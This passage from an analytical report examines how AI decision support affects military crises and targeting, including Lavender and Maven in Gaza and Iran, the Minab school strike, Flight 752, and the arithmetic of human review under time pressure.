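Almost all of these studies let the model decide. Some compare its decisions with people's, but the people never see its advice. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), for example, gave the same Taiwan crisis separately to a committee of people and to an unmodified GPT-4. Such comparisons can show that a model would act differently from a human committee, but not that its advice would change the committee's mind.

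Even a very aggressive adviser has little effect if nobody follows its advice. In a hypothetical example, a president deciding alone would order a strike in 20% of crises, and a model recommends one in 50%, independently of the president's view. If the president follows the model in one disagreement out of ten, strikes rise to 23% of crises, and if the president follows it in half of them, strikes rise to 35%. The simulations provide some evidence about what the model recommends but none about how often leaders would follow it when they disagree.

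The closest thing to a test is the Carnegie workshop on an imaginary Taiwan crisis, described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). Participants asked many questions about a hypothetical AI assistant and wanted to weigh its recommendations against those of the human experts in the room. To them the assistant was "just another voice", and one they did not yet have confidence in. But the workshop had no working model and no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the participants' choices changed.

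One participant compared having an AI at such a meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge an AI that seems all-knowing, and that pressure to agree with it could sideline even very experienced experts. They add that the agency that builds the adviser may gain influence. If the Pentagon owns the best system, for example, the president may hear more military options and fewer diplomatic ones.

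Experiments with simpler kinds of advice don't settle whether leaders would follow a language model's recommendations. US security experts were less willing to act on intelligence that AI had analysed, which suggests that leaders might discount a model's advice. But about half of the US cadets who worked with a robot assistant changed a life-and-death choice in an imaginary war after it advised them to. Unlike a label on a radar screen, a language model can answer objections, which could make its advice more persuasive or make the weak points in that advice easier to find.

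### When a model generates too many scenarios

A language model might also influence leaders without recommending anything. Some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that leaders will receive so many realistic scenarios of escalation that they lose their sense of how likely escalation is. A human staff may write three or four scenarios for a crisis, while a model can write hundreds in an afternoon.

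The argument has three steps. First, people tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily picture it, so repeatedly reading about nuclear war may make it seem probable. Second, leaders who expect an attack may then see one in ambiguous events, such as a missile unit leaving its base for an exercise. Third, if they put their own forces on alert as a precaution, the other side's model may treat the alert as evidence of an attack, so each side's fears will seem confirmed.

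The first step rests on a real confusion between how often a scenario appears and how likely it is. How often a model writes about nuclear war depends on its training, its instructions and the rules it was given. Planners who treated the results of Payne's simulation as a forecast would conclude that about 95% of such crises lead to the use of nuclear weapons. No crisis between nuclear powers has led to the use of nuclear weapons. That record is too short to prove that the risk is low, but it is hard to reconcile with 95%.

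The Soviet VRYAN model is a partial precedent for the second step. Its scores may have strengthened fears that leaders already had, but it produced a single number rather than a stream of vivid scenarios.

There are also good reasons to doubt the argument. Armed forces used war games and worst-case scenarios long before language models existed, and leaders know that a scenario is not a prediction. Vivid descriptions of nuclear war might frighten leaders into caution. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI assistant could break up groupthink by challenging a preferred plan or proposing options nobody had considered.

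So far, the case for this danger rests on psychology, historical analogies and imagined crises. The effect may well depend on which scenarios the staff select, because no president will read hundreds of them. An aide who passes on the five most dramatic would give a much more frightening picture than one who picks five at random.

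## How closely did people check AI-assisted targets in Gaza and Iran?

People seem to have approved some targets in Gaza and Iran with very little checking, mostly because their commanders had set loose rules or were in a hurry. The evidence is much weaker than for the Vincennes, where investigators had the ship's data tapes. Most of it comes from unnamed officers who spoke to reporters, and both militaries have kept nearly all their records secret.

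### What Gospel and Lavender produce

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, such as a house that militants may be using as a command post. In November 2023, the Israeli military described it on its website as a way to produce targets quickly.

Much less is known about Lavender, which recommends people as targets. The main source is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Another system, Where's Daddy?, which Nadibaidze and colleagues also review, reportedly alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. He was easier to find there, but bombing the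 home would probably kill his family too.

All but the last of the claims below come from Abraham's sources.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Reported; the military denies that it was a list of people approved for attack |
| A check of several hundred names found about 10% of them wrong | Reported |
| Early in the war, officers took about 20 seconds to approve a target | Disputed |
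| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Reported; The New York Times later described an order with a limit of 20 |
| Commanders several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander | Reported |
| Analysts examine every target independently | The military's account; Abraham's sources contradict it |

If 10% of the whole list was wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked.

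The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. By its account, AI systems help in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of preparing a target. Other people then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review the facts and whether an attack would be lawful. The commander is supposed to look at the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and any intercepted communications.

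These written procedures are sensible, and many strikes may have followed them. But Abraham's sources were describing what officers did in the first weeks of the war. The military does not appear to have published how often its reviewers rejected a target, which would be far better evidence of scrutiny than a list of steps.

### Twenty seconds, and who set the rules

According to Abraham's sources, officers spent the 20 seconds mainly on making sure that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The approval was close to a nominal check, because an officer might notice the mistake if a militant had given his old phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

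Kahn and colleagues disagree with the many writers who have taken the 20 seconds as proof of automation bias. Citing a Washington Post article, they say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. In other words, commanders set the level of confidence required before a name became a target.

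Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote and don't say how long the reviews took, so the 20-second figure remains disputed. Their point about commanders has stronger support, some of it from Abraham's article. One of his sources said that the number of names depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas member, and that a broad definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war an order let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than was usual in earlier wars. People set that limit, though software may have estimated how many civilians were in a building. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it had continued to follow the law.

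Both accounts could be true. If a commander lowers the cut-off and asks officers to confirm only that the target is a man, an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds is following orders and may not trust the software at all. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. That sounds more like deference to the software, but Abraham's sources said the army had told them to treat the recommendations that way, after the check of several hundred names put Lavender's accuracy at 90%.

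Training officers to be more sceptical of software would do little to prevent a repeat if their orders don't give them time to question it. A higher cut-off or a lower limit on civilian deaths would change the outcome even if every officer deferred completely. No public record from the war shows whether officers approved the software's names more readily than names from human analysts under the same orders. In the survey experiment with Israeli military personnel, participants approved the software's recommendations less readily than those from human analysts.

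### What Maven does

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces used it in 2026 to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, then generated plans for the direction of attack and the munitions to use. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems, according to ABC 17 News.

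Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts differ on how much Claude did in the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says Maven running Claude helped generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may overlap, since a summary of which sites look most important is already partly a recommendation.

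With Maven's help, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 that had handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues, who take this comparison from earlier research, also say that Maven made accurate targeting a hundred times faster. The two claims may be the same finding, because 2,000 is a hundred times 20.

The claim is plausible as a measure of output. Much of the work in 2003 was presumably moving data between systems by hand, which computers do better. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were right, and some of those 2,000 people probably noticed mistakes as they worked. The Army's demonstration also took place before the war with Iran, so it can't show how well 20 people would cope with thousands of real targets.

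Maven was poor at recognising objects a few years ago. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times, it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. It has probably improved a lot since then, but the figures are a reason for people to check its output carefully.

It is hard to tell how well that checking works, partly because the Pentagon may not know which strikes involved AI. In early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets the US had just struck in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. But when critics later asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech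 Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If the Pentagon keeps no record of which targets the software suggested, it can't tell whether officers approve the software's bad targets more readily than an analyst's.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession and that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school. It says that between 170 and 264 pupils were there and that at least 165 people died. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children.

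The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A preliminary military inquiry had concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. The intended target was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the school stood on part of the site. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings included the school.

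In a letter, 25 senators listed failures that, according to the press, the unpublished investigation had found (U.S. Senate, 2026). These failures, together with other reporting, show how many chances people had to notice the school.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's review in 2019 | The analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database | Press accounts of the investigation |
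| Several later reviews | Nobody updated the database | The same |
| Warnings that the intelligence was old | Senior commanders bypassed them | Unnamed sources, to CNN |
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence, an optional step | Unclear whether anyone asked for it | The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Usual practice; unclear whether anyone flagged the site for a computer comparison of old and new images | Former officials, to Albergotti |

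The third row is the most damaging. In a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, two sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the commanders overrode a correct database warning that the information was old. They may well have believed the warning and decided to take the risk.

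The rush was also hard to excuse. A Patriot crew that sees a missile symbol on its screen has to decide right away, but this target was a building, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Somebody could have looked at a recent picture of the building in that time.

### Did AI play any part?

Nobody has established publicly whether AI contributed to the strike. Central Command declined to comment in March, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

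Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blamed people. They said a fixed site like the base would have come from a list of targets that the US had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving ones. The 2019 note supports their account, because the mistake was in the database years before the war. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer analysis of the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but AI would have helped only if someone had assigned it to check the site.

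Six months later, three senior Democratic senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this claim.

The two accounts could both be true, because a system that ranks targets from a database will also rank the ones that are wrong. Maven could have put the Minab site high on a list for the first day without having created the error, and the list would have looked just as authoritative as one based on fresh images. Lawfare similarly argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI spreads the effects of bad data with unprecedented speed and scale. Alternatively, planners may have taken the site straight from the old target list, with no involvement from AI.

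AI may have contributed less directly by increasing the number of targets that people had to review. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. With a few dozen targets, someone might have had time to follow up each warning about old intelligence. But commanders could have struck fewer targets on the first day, so the software's speed would be at most part of the explanation.

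The US had also let its capacity for review shrink. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), a May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, which the law required it to keep.

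The full investigation might settle what role AI played. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). CNN's sources said that by early July leaders still hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that nearly always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it was taking a long time because the failures went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were in November, but no report appears to have come out by early December.

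### Approving a target and verifying it

Witnesses told Congress at a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure real control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. Critics at the hearing also warned about the speed of AI targeting. An officer can approve a target in seconds, but verifying it may mean requesting a new satellite image or asking another agency what it knows, and software that ranks targets faster doesn't shorten those steps.

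The three senators' letter, which became public less than a week later, mentioned another case, in which American intelligence allegedly included false information generated by AI and the military aborted an operation to intercept an unspecified target. The senators gave no details, so it is unclear whether an officer caught the mistake or the operation failed for another reason. If someone did catch it, the case would be a useful counterexample to Minab. Successful checks rarely make the news, so the public record probably makes human review look worse than it is.

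A bill from July 2026 would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That could catch a target that a language model had invented. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the official target database was a non-AI source and would have identified the site as a naval base. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem because its second check relied on the same missing reply as the first. A second source helps only if it would not repeat the first one's mistake, which in Minab meant a recent image or the analyst's note.

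### When every target is lawful

Even a properly verified target may be unwise to strike. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local population against the troops. When software produces thousands of lawful targets, policy advisers have much less time to consider whether forces should strike each one.

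Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI also removes the restraint that a shortage of targets used to impose. Even if officers checked every target carefully and approved only lawful ones, the army would still destroy far more than before. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, in which conscience and strategy restrain armies least.

The argument works only if a shortage of targets limited the destruction. Some evidence suggests that it did in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that with the new system it produced 100 a day and attacked half of them. Kochavi was proud of the system and was comparing a war with quieter years, so software doesn't account for all of the increase he described. Even so, an army that can find only 50 targets a year will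 soon run out of them in a war.

States might seek the same destruction without AI targeting systems, a possibility Shereshevsky himself leaves open. In the winter of 1999–2000, Russian forces left much of Grozny, the Chechen capital, in ruins with artillery and bombs, and they did so without machine-generated target lists. An army that runs out of specific targets can shell whole districts instead, which may kill even more civilians.

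The evidence from Gaza suggests that both sides are partly right. The people who gave the order of 7 October 2023 wanted a much more destructive campaign than in earlier wars and would probably have found some way to wage one. But permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant allowed far more strikes with a list of 37,000 names than it would have if analysts had known the names and addresses of only a few hundred junior militants. So the software probably increased the destruction, though by less than a count of its targets would suggest, because the military would have dropped some of those bombs anyway.

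Shereshevsky and Shany consider changing the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. One version would presume that a strike assisted by decision support is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either change would address the cause of the problem better than a longer review of each target would, but Shereshevsky sees two difficulties. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender who knew the limit could hide more fighters among civilians so that strikes on them would exceed it.

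## When does a human check become nominal under time pressure?

Time pressure can make a human check nominal by leaving the reviewer about as likely to reject a correct recommendation as a wrong one. Other pressures can have the same effect, and some quick checks are still effective.

### Measuring what approval adds

Let e be the share of a machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. The chance that a recommendation is wrong and the reviewer approves it is e(1 − c). The chance that it is right and the reviewer approves it is (1 − e)(1 − f). Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives the error rate among approved recommendations:

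e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations with e = 10%, c = 60% and f = 5%, they reject 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. (These values are illustrative, as are later values of e, c and f without a named source.) Of the 895 that remain, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5%. If the reviewer instead rejects 5% of both kinds, 95 of the 950 approved recommendations are wrong. This is the same 10% as before the review, so an approved recommendation is no more likely to be right than an unreviewed one.

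If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 30% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones leaves the error rate among approved strikes at 10%. There are fewer strikes, but those that go ahead are no more accurate, so a high rejection rate proves little about scrutiny. A very low rate is more informative, because reviewers who reject only 1% of all recommendations can catch at most a tenth of the errors.

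An army could measure c and f by slipping recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong into the reviewers' normal work. About a dozen of each would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones from one who rejects both at the same rate. If the reviewer rejected only 10% of the wrong ones, the test would take more than 400 of each, so an army could easily fail to notice when a weak check stopped working altogether.

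### The arithmetic of volume

Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or 21 people reviewing for eight hours each. At 20 seconds each, the disputed figure for Lavender in Gaza, one person can review them all in under six hours.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, according to Task & Purpose. Reviewing those 500 targets a day at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, which eleven people could cover by working less than eight hours each. The number of targets alone therefore did not force anybody to approve them in seconds, though the figure leaves out any targets that reviewers rejected. Ten minutes is also too short to get a new satellite image of a building.

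Reviewers who are short of time will probably verify some recommendations and approve nearly all the rest unchecked. Suppose again that the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and that verification catches 80% of wrong recommendations but mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. When reviewers have no time to verify, they reject 5% of recommendations, whether right or wrong, on a vague suspicion.

| Share of recommendations verified | c | f | Error rate among approved |
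|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Half | 42.5% | 5% | 6.3% |
| One in ten | 12.5% | 5% | 9.3% |
| None | 5% | 5% | 10% |

One person on an eight-hour shift could verify 48 of 1,000 recommendations at ten minutes each. If that person picked them at random, the error rate would fall only to about 9.7%. A much better choice would be the recommendations that could do the most harm, such as strikes on buildings where many people live.

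### What else brings c and f together

More time helps little if the reviewer can only recheck the machine's own evidence, as with the Patriot crew's radio query to the Tornado. To raise c, the reviewer needs a source that could show the machine is wrong, such as a camera, a flight schedule or a colleague with a different radar.

Errors are also hard to catch when they are rare. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and an officer reviews 50 per shift, a wrong one comes up about once in two shifts. On most shifts, an officer who approved everything would be correct every time. A careful officer with c = 60% and f = 5% would block about eight right recommendations for every wrong one. Colleagues would mostly notice the right recommendations being blocked, and the officer would seem like a nuisance.

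Tired or overloaded people check badly even when errors are common. Cummings and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators settled on wrong explanations and ignored some information that contradicted them. Military reviewers face a similar risk because long quiet periods often end in a burst of urgent decisions.

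Penalties can make a reviewer approve almost anything. Suppose a service punishes an officer nine times as heavily for rejecting a correct recommendation as for approving a wrong one. An officer who cared only about avoiding punishment would reject a recommendation only if at least 90% sure it was wrong. Few people are that sure after a minute's thought, so both c and f would fall close to zero. The investigation of Stanislav Petrov's conduct probably discouraged other Soviet duty officers from trusting their doubts.

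The last problem arises when a system with a human on the loop fires by default. Suppose again that e = 10%, c = 60% and f = 5%, but that the reviewer responds in time to only four recommendations in five. If the system holds fire when it gets no response, 4.5% of the shots are still wrong. If it fires instead, 5.7% are wrong, and that share rises to 9% when the reviewer responds to only one recommendation in five.

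### What time pressure did in experiments

The experimental evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, tested whether people rely more on automation under time pressure. One of those colleagues, M. L. Cummings, also co-ran the experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles.

Participants assigned missiles to missions, by hand or by asking the software for a plan. The software's plans always followed the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission required, but usually weren't the best available. Participants had five minutes in the easier version. In the harder version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again.

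Time pressure doubled the odds that people used the software more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but it did not significantly change their overall performance. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure was too mild to hurt performance, or that the software compensated for it.

This is weak evidence about nominal checks. The analysis covered only 16 people, mostly from MIT, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. Participants in the harder version also had to plan twice, which gave them a second reason to call the software. The software never broke the fixed rules, so relying on it more was probably sensible, and the experiment couldn't test whether hurried people stop noticing serious mistakes.

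Some participants refused to use an algorithm they didn't know, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. Several others realised afterwards that they should have used it, but said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant who scored best in the harder version made a fast check that added something, accepting the software's new plan as good enough and then changing one pair of missiles.

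The number of things a person must supervise may matter as much as the deadline. In the Tomahawk experiment, performance fell at 16 missiles whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two. Cummings and colleagues add that air traffic control studies found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. Neither these experiments nor Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-recognition test shows how c and f change when only the deadline changes.

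### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the US drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected the US to hit back and had positioned mobile air-defence units around Tehran, but they left the city's airspace open.

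The fullest outside account is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a government team that also used classified intelligence. The times below are local, and the exact ones come from Iranian investigators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About midnight | A Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles, arrives west of Tehran |
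| About 02:00 | Iran fires missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| 04:54 | The vehicle moves 100 metres, according to Iran |
| 05:00–05:39 | Four airliners take off from the same airport as flight 752 |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after military approval |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre, according to Iran |
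| 06:14:39 | The operator fires |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The Guards' aerospace commander, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds between detection and launch, including 20 after the attempted call. Perhaps Hajizadeh was counting only the last part of the decision, but the shorter figure also makes the mistake easier to excuse.

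The system gave the operator a wrong bearing, but no public account describes software recommending the shot. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), someone had failed to align the vehicle's system with north after the move, so everything on the display appeared 107 degrees off (Iran's final report gives 105). An airliner climbing out of the airport to the southeast looked like an object approaching Tehran from the southwest, roughly the direction of Iraq, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

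The operator had reasons to expect a cruise missile. Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The Canadian team adds that attackers usually target air-defence vehicles first, which puts their crews under intense pressure. A crew that waits too long to fire may be killed.

In principle, the operator had several ways to check.

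| Possible check | What it might have shown | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Height and speed on the display | A climbing aircraft | It is unclear how precisely this unit showed height |
| Electronic identification query | A civilian transponder | Russian equipment may use a different radio band from airliners |
| The vehicle's camera | Flashing anti-collision lights | It was dark, and lights near the horizon can interfere |
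| The coordination centre | A civil flight the military had just cleared | The call did not get through |

The Canadian team is not quite consistent about how much the operator could have worked out alone. It says in one passage that a Tor in good condition should let its operator distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner, and in another that the system can't easily do so by itself. Both could be right if the data were available but took skill and time to interpret. The misalignment should not have affected the recorded speed or climb, so these were the operator's best chance of noticing the mistake without help.

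The requirement to get permission turned out to be the least effective check. Under Iranian procedure, an operator who couldn't reach the coordination centre and had no order to fire was not authorised to fire. But the operator was evidently able to launch without the centre's consent, so the choice to hold fire was left to one frightened person. The centre never heard about the decision to launch and so could not reject it.

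Much of this account relies on Iran's unverified claims. The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator tried to call. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the Iranian scenario plausible but says Iran provided no evidence for it. Iran's final report also left out the military's conduct beyond the operator's own actions, which protects his superiors.

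A few more seconds might not have helped. After the first launch, the target kept flying for another 30 seconds, and the operator fired again. As far as anyone knows, he had no new source of information in that time.

People had hours to catch the misalignment. Nine flights had left the airport that day before flight 752. Iran says the error began when the vehicle moved at 04:54 and that the vehicle stayed on standby until 06:07, so it would not have tracked the four flights in between. The Canadian team finds the standby claim hard to believe, because Iran's air defences were on their highest alert. If the vehicle was operating, those flights should also have appeared in the wrong place, and its commanders should have noticed that its reports didn't match their own.

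### When waiting is the greater risk

The operator's hurry would have been reasonable if the target had been a cruise missile. At 250 metres per second, a missile covers 12 kilometres, the lower estimate of the Tor's range, in 48 seconds, so an operator who waited a minute for a call back could have lost the chance to stop it.

In missile defence, an approval that comes too late has the same effect as a rejection. Suppose a share e of a system's recommended shots are wrong, and a human check stops a share c of the wrong shots but also rejects a share f of the right ones. If W is the harm done by a wrong shot and M the harm done by failing to take a right one, the check does more good than harm when e × c × W is greater than (1 − e) × f × M. With e = 10%, c = 60% and f = 5%, this is true when a wrong shot does more than three-quarters as much harm as a missed one. If the check also makes a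 fifth of approvals come too late, a wrong shot has to do more than three times as much harm as a missed one for the check to be worthwhile.

The error rate matters even more. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and no approvals come late, a check with the same c and f is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does more than eight times as much harm as a missed one. That may well be true near a busy airport, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people, but probably not for a battery facing a salvo of ballistic missiles with no aircraft nearby.

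Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but it would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let operational commanders waive the rule. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving by reflex, but it wouldn't be enough time to consult another source. The operator who shot down flight 752 had more than 40 seconds.

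A fast decision can also be a good one if an expert makes it and recognises the situation, as experienced officers did in the Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster. An officer who has seen a thousand tracks and learned what each one was may spot a climbing airliner in two seconds. But this skill depends on practice with the relevant cases. The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that the Tor operator may have been a trainer on the system. If so, he presumably knew the equipment well, but he may never have practised on a misaligned display with airliners overhead.

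Faster software can also give experts more to recognise. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of the information they had collected "on the floor". If software finds the one report that contradicts a target, c can rise even though the reviewer spends less time reviewing.

### Deciding before the crisis

People can also exercise judgement beforehand by setting limits on what a system may attack. They can spend days deciding on those limits and consult people who would never be in the vehicle. A commander might forbid engagements in an airline corridor, require a higher score near a city, or allow automatic fire only at objects faster than any airliner.

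The same formula applies to a limit of this kind because it also blocks some wrong recommendations and some right ones. A speed limit that blocked 80% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones would cut a 10% error rate to 2.3%, which is lower than the rate with the c = 60% reviewer. It would not require anyone to react in time, and it would work just as well at the end of a night shift.

Iran could have set several limits before flight 752 took off, most obviously by closing the airspace over Tehran. Iran stopped using four air corridors near the Iraqi border about an hour before the flight left, but its military rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner leaving Tehran as low. The Canadian team considers that assessment severely flawed. Commanders could also have kept the Tor away from the airport's flight paths or made sure it received the list of flights the military was clearing.

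A limit that depends on a faulty sensor can fail along with it. Some countries with older missile systems mark airline corridors by hand on the radar display. On the misaligned Tor, flight 752 would have appeared outside its corridor, which might have made it look more suspicious. But if the vehicle had been tracking the earlier flights, they would have appeared outside their corridors too, and a string of airliners in the wrong place might have led someone to check the alignment. Closed airspace would have protected the passengers whatever the display showed.

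Limits also fail when the people who set them imagine the wrong situation. Programmers had also chosen Patriot's overly broad missile criteria in advance. Cummings and colleagues see a similar weakness in adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as the workload changes. A designer can choose an event to trigger the shift, but such a system will probably handle unexpected events badly.

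### The Air Force's planning trials

Faster decisions need not be worse. In 2025 the US Air Force held three short trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built planning tools in two weeks, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of its battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and assign targets. The first trial took place in Las Vegas in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

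| Trial | People alone | Machines | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | No times given | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, summer | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH 3, September | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of the best machine's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 2, the tools had to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said afterwards that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts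 can be true, because people's plans may have been flawed too.

The results of DASH 3 support that explanation. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that only 48% of the plans people produced were viable and tactically valid. That is low for trained officers, and it weakens the assumption that slow human work is a safe baseline. But the comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance, and Henley, who works for the Air Force's public affairs office, gives no figure for a typical machine. The trial also simulated weather only by hand.

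A human check would have very different effects at these two levels of quality. One DASH 2 tool produced valid recommendations only 70% of the time, though its developers could have raised this above 90% with a single change. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad plans (c) and rejects 5% of good ones (f) would reduce that tool's error rate among approved plans from 30% to about 15%, which is still poor. With the best DASH 3 tool, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate from 3% to 1.3%, but would reject more than two good plans for every bad one.

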